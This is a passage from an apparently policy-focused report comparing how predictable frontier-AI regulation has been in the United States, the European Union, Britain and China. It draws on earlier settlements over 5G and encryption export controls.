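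The two rounds over 5G are the most useful comparison, because the agencies and much of the technology stayed the same. In the second round, Congress had set a deadline, the two agencies published matching dates, and the companies that stood to gain were paying much of the cost. The agencies had also had a bad scare and several years to learn from it, so the statute doesn't fully explain the better outcome.

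### Where frontier AI is different

The most obvious difference between frontier AI and these earlier technologies is how fast it changes. Altimeters last for about 30 years, so the FAA can reasonably give some aircraft owners until 2034 to replace them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public in June. Even the biotechnology framework, a fairly quick settlement, took the White House about two years to write.

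Agreements reached slowly can still work if they divide duties and leave the technical details for later. But the biotechnology framework divided duties by product, and a single frontier model can find flaws in a bank's software, advise a doctor and write advertisements, so it doesn't fit one product category. Agencies could instead divide duties by risk, with the NSA testing for hacking and health officials testing for biological dangers, but someone would still have to decide whether the model as a whole could go on sale.

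Officials in the 1990s could also use the length of an encryption key and the price of computers to estimate when the key would stop being secure. Nobody has an equally simple way to predict when an AI model will be able to break into a hospital's network, so a settlement on frontier AI would have to cope with surprises that an encryption settlement did not.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes agreements easier to reach. The FAA needed promises from 21 companies, while the White House got six to sign the Accord. But having so few developers also removes much of the pressure that ended the encryption controls. Programmers all over the world could write strong encryption at home, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that officials can find. The government may therefore be able to keep restricting American models for much longer than it restricted encryption,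 and to keep changing the restrictions.

In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was still well behind the leading American models at attacking networks. If Chinese models catch up, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 would achieve about as little as the 40-bit limit on exported encryption did. Even then, the government might not relax its policy as it did in 2000. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made online banking safer even as it made the NSA's work harder. A model that can attack networks may do more harm as it spreads, and officials could reasonably respond with stricter rules at home.

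Because there are few developers, there are also few parties who can sue without putting their business at risk. Bernstein was a graduate student when he brought his case and had no products waiting for a licence. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but did not challenge the June order in court. Other developers have been even less willing to fight an administration that can restrict their next model.

Secrecy may be the hardest difference to overcome. The NSA classified the cipher in the Clipper chip, but Blaze could still test the device and publish what was wrong with it. The FAA shared the measurements from its 2022 test flights with AT&T and Verizon, so both sides could argue from the same data. Outsiders can test a public model such as Fable 5, but they can't see the government's threshold for a covered model or the assessment behind the June order.

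In 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Thirteen of its committee's 16 members obtained security clearances and heard the government's secret evidence. The committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended gradually relaxing export controls on encryption and concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified material. Congress could ask a similar committee to examine the evidence for the June order and say how much of it needs to stay secret. The encryption study took about two and a half years, and at that pace a committee appointed now would report in mid-2029.

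## Whether the European Union, Britain and China are more predictable

In the United States, the president shares power with agencies, courts and Congress. Other governments divide power differently, so comparing them can help show how much of the unpredictability is peculiar to the American presidency. The European Union has a binding statute on AI, Britain has a prime minister who can usually count on a majority in Parliament, and China has one ruling party above many competing ministries.

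The same measures can apply to each: how much notice companies got before a change, how many major reversals occurred between January 2025 and early December 2026, and whether a developer could have planned for them. A reversal here means a government undid a rule it had adopted or abandoned a policy it had publicly committed to. Deciding which reversals are major takes some judgement, so large differences in the counts matter more than the exact numbers.

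### The European Union

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament insisted on adding some. A year after ChatGPT's release, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of those duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They won lighter duties but not a purely voluntary system. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024. New technology and lobbying changed European policy too, but companies could follow most of the argument from published drafts.

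The act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document how it works, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of this. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets that condition. It also has to:

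- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attackers

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, so the statute allows the kind of adjustment Kupor wants.

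These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year after the act entered into force, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The dates were set long before the details were available. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due by May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

The EU later moved the dates for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and Poland also wanted more time. In early July more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be "no pause". But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had made simpler regulation a priority. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for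 technology, had already said that a delay was possible if technical standards weren't ready. The standards weren't ready, and by November France and Germany also wanted a delay.

The Commission proposed one that month in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cuatrecasas followed the package's progress in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, these are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The legislators gave up some flexibility so that companies would know when to be ready.

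The EU nearly ran out of time to postpone its August 2026 deadline. Mondaq, a site that republishes legal analysis, reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of disagreements over products already covered by EU safety law. While the change was pending, the compliance site Agent Liability EU advised companies to keep plans ready for both dates. The member states approved the final text on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law firm Cooley notes that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A company that had spent heavily to meet that deadline lost money by relying on the original law.

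The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models. The table shows the status of the main parts of the act in early December 2026. The labelling dates come from the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and the dates for the new bans come from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Part of the act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
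| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, though models already on sale then have until August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| New bans, on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | In force since 2 December |
| High-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

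The Omnibus also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

American-style surprises can also happen under a binding statute. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It returned after four weeks, a longer outage than Fable 5's 18 days. But the Italian authority published its order, its legal grounds and, within two weeks, a list of what OpenAI had to change. Other developers could read these and avoid the same mistakes. They could not learn from the talks between Lutnick and Anthropic in the same way, because those talks were private.

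Under the AI Act, the Commission can also restrict or recall a general-purpose model. It normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, but can skip this in urgent cases. The main test of the EU's predictability will therefore come when the Commission thinks a popular model is dangerous.

The European case supports the view that presidential discretion is a large part of why US policy is hard to predict. Von der Leyen could not change a deadline by signing an order, and delaying one took more than eight months even though many governments and companies wanted the delay. The case also weakens the idea that AI changes too fast for statutes, since the duties for the most capable models kept their original dates through two years of rapid progress. Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, but companies that opposed it had time to object.

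The downside for Europeans may be slower access to new models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU compared with the United States. The figure for Britain, which has no AI statute, was 7 per cent, so the AI Act can't be the only cause.

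### Britain

Britain had no frontier-AI law by 2025, even though the Labour Party had promised one in its 2024 manifesto and won a majority of more than 170 seats. This suggests that a deadlocked Congress is not the main reason US policy is hard to predict.

Britain's original plan was narrow: companies would have had to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, the Guardian reported. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would bring in the law within a year. The bill would have made binding the promises developers had already made to let governments test their models.

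Ministers then hesitated. In early 2025 one senior Labour source said there were still no firm proposals, while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies (Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*). Ministers also wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration, which opposed regulation. An unnamed critic in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* warned that the uncertainty could hold back investment and said the EU had given businesses certainty, though the Commission proposed its own delay nine months later.

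By the summer of 2025 ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which drew in more opponents. The technology department wanted to attract developers, while the culture department had to answer to musicians, authors and publishers. In late 2024 the government had preferred to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Most of the creative industries rejected this, according to *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred that approach. The chair of a House of Lords committee welcomed the change in Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

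The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, again had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Instead, the government offered to let companies test new products under relaxed rules, according to Lewis Silkin.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the technology department in his first week. He split its AI work among three departments, according to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The AI Security Institute went to a new department serving the prime minister, the business department took frontier technologies and the adoption of AI, and the culture department got a team that builds AI tools for government. One consultant told Ball that people in technology policy would now have to speak to three times as many officials. In September ministers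 admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another department, according to Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

Pressure for a law grew that month. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinated them.

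Ministers gave mixed signals in reply. On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). Within about two weeks he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, his reason was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating this, because a developer can use licensed material and usually risks a lawsuit rather than a prosecution.

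While British ministers argued against an AI bill, they were adding powers over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies. In August the government proposed letting ministers ban a technology supplier from those sectors without publicly naming it or sending it the order, according to Martin (2026), *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. On 19 October it proposed further powers over AI. Smith, who opposes them, writes that they would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. She expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine the proposal, a week later.

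Those powers resemble parts of the bill Labour promised in 2024, but a developer watching for an AI bill could easily have missed them. The developer would still have some time to prepare. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons was still considering changes to the cybersecurity bill on 24 November.

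Burnham prefers to seek international principles before a British AI law. He had talked since September of using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a deal (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve good purposes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants agreement at a summit in November 2027, and the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

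Britain has a reasonable case for waiting. It depends on foreign companies for frontier models, and Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest ones (Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). But waiting makes British policy depend on governments that Burnham doesn't control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he needs both the United States and China on board. If the US government can't say what it will require next year, a British law that has to follow an agreement with Washington will also be hard to predict.

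Britain has clearly reversed itself twice since January 2025, on the testing bill and on copyright, but neither reversal suddenly imposed a duty on anyone. A developer that ignored ministers' promises and assumed it would face no binding testing law would have been right for more than two years. British AI policy has hardly changed, and it has been much more reliable than the promises made about it.

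So a parliamentary majority was not enough to produce a statute. The case strengthens the fragmentation and lobbying explanations, because the fight over copyright set departments and industries against one another. It also shows that a prime minister, like a president, can reorganize a government quickly. Burnham did not need a vote in Parliament to abolish the department that had been working on AI since 2023.

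### China

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that the country's one-party government decided on dams, coal and oil through years of bargaining among officials. Below the top leaders, ministries and provinces often had equal rank, so none could order another to cooperate. A big project needed the agreement of many bodies, each with its own budget and interests, and a policy could stall or change whenever one of them withdrew support. Political scientists call this theory fragmented authoritarianism.

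AI policy in China has many of the same features, including authority divided among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also a Communist Party office, controls online content and usually leads on AI rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants a strong AI industry and oversees many technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and helps set ethics rules, the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, and the police handle crime and security.

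China's rules for generative AI show how much a draft can loosen when agencies negotiate. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. Seven agencies, including the CAC, issued the final version on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. It was much easier on developers than the draft.

| | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
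| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public in China |
| Training data | The developer must guarantee that it is true and accurate | The developer must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| After a prohibited answer | Retrain the model within three months to stop it happening again | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
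| Users' identities | Users must give their real identities | No such requirement in these rules |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None of its own; other laws apply |

The change about training data probably mattered most, because nobody could guarantee that billions of web pages were true. A developer could have predicted, without reading either text, that the agencies would keep the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

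Bargaining among ministries is a plausible explanation for these changes, since bodies that promote industry joined the CAC in issuing the rules. But Chinese companies and legal scholars had also criticised the draft, and on 28 April the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for more attention to developing general AI. The ministries may have been responding to that call. Outsiders can compare the draft with the final rules but can't see the discussions in between, so they can't tell how much each influence contributed.

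Chinese developers got about four months between the first draft and the day the rules applied. They got almost a year for the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC published in draft in September 2024 and which took effect in September 2025. They can also see some of the tests. A technical document from February 2024 says a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. Chinese developers therefore know more about the government's censorship test than American developers know about the NSA's threshold for a "covered" model. How long approval will take is harder to predict, because the CAC tests the models itself and can make a company try again.

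China, like Britain, has yet to pass a general AI law. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft law, but the 2025 plan referred only to making progress on AI legislation. Lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a short article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The CAC also continued to write rules for particular uses of AI, and took comments until 25 January 2026 on draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

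Policy was much harder to follow where officials did not publish drafts. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly said that Nvidia's H200 chips were not allowed into the country. About two weeks later the government reportedly approved purchases by several large companies. That month the Commerce Ministry also began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had broken rules on exporting technology. Manus had already moved to Singapore, so its founders might reasonably have thought that Chinese export rules no longer applied to them.

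The party's leaders can also override the process. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, reportedly on President Xi Jinping's orders. In *High Wire* (2024), the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this makes policy swing, because agencies hold back until the leadership signals that it wants action, then compete to look tough, and ease off only when the damage becomes obvious.

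The Chinese case therefore partly supports both the fragmentation and the discretion explanations. China's ministries compete at least as much as American agencies do, but routine rules are fairly predictable because the ministries usually settle their differences before the final text appears. The sudden changes come from leaders and officials who can act without publishing anything first. By September 2026, Gold was contrasting even Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI alone.

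### The four governments compared

The American column counts only decisions about models, and would be worse if it included chips.

| | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | Hours for the June directive; the August framework was never published | More than eight months for the Omnibus, but only days between the final text and the old deadline | Years of talk about a bill; about a week before debate on the October clause | Four months to a year for published rules; little or none for chip imports |
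| Major reversals since January 2025 | At least four: Biden's order revoked, a turn to early review, the June directive, and its withdrawal | One, on high-risk systems | Two, on the testing bill and on copyright | None on published model rules; at least one on chips |
| Could a developer have planned? | For the revocation, yes; for the June directive, no | Yes for general-purpose models; high-risk systems needed two plans | Yes, by assuming that no testing law would pass | Mostly, for models; not for chips or foreign takeovers |
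| Explanation it most supports | See the earlier evidence | Discretion, because limiting it made policy steadier | Fragmentation and lobbying | Fragmentation for slow bargaining; discretion for shocks |

Authority is divided in all four places, so that alone can't explain why the United States had more sudden changes. The pace of AI can't explain it either, since all four governments faced roughly the same technology. With the European and Chinese rules that developers could plan for, officials published a draft and then waited before enforcing it. The surprises in China, like those in the United States, came through channels that let officials skip this step.

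The comparison makes the EU, Britain and China look somewhat more predictable than they are. Most frontier developers are American, so officials in Washington usually have to deal with a new model first. The European Commission has never had to decide within a day whether to block foreign users from a European model, and Burnham has no British equivalent of Fable 5 to restrict. Governments outside the US might also improvise if they faced such decisions. Italy's regulator acted quickly when it had concerns about ChatGPT.

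Predictable policy isn't necessarily good policy. Chinese developers can be almost certain that regulators won't approve a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre. British developers could count on there being no law requiring their models to be tested, which was convenient for them but did little to address concerns about what those models could do.
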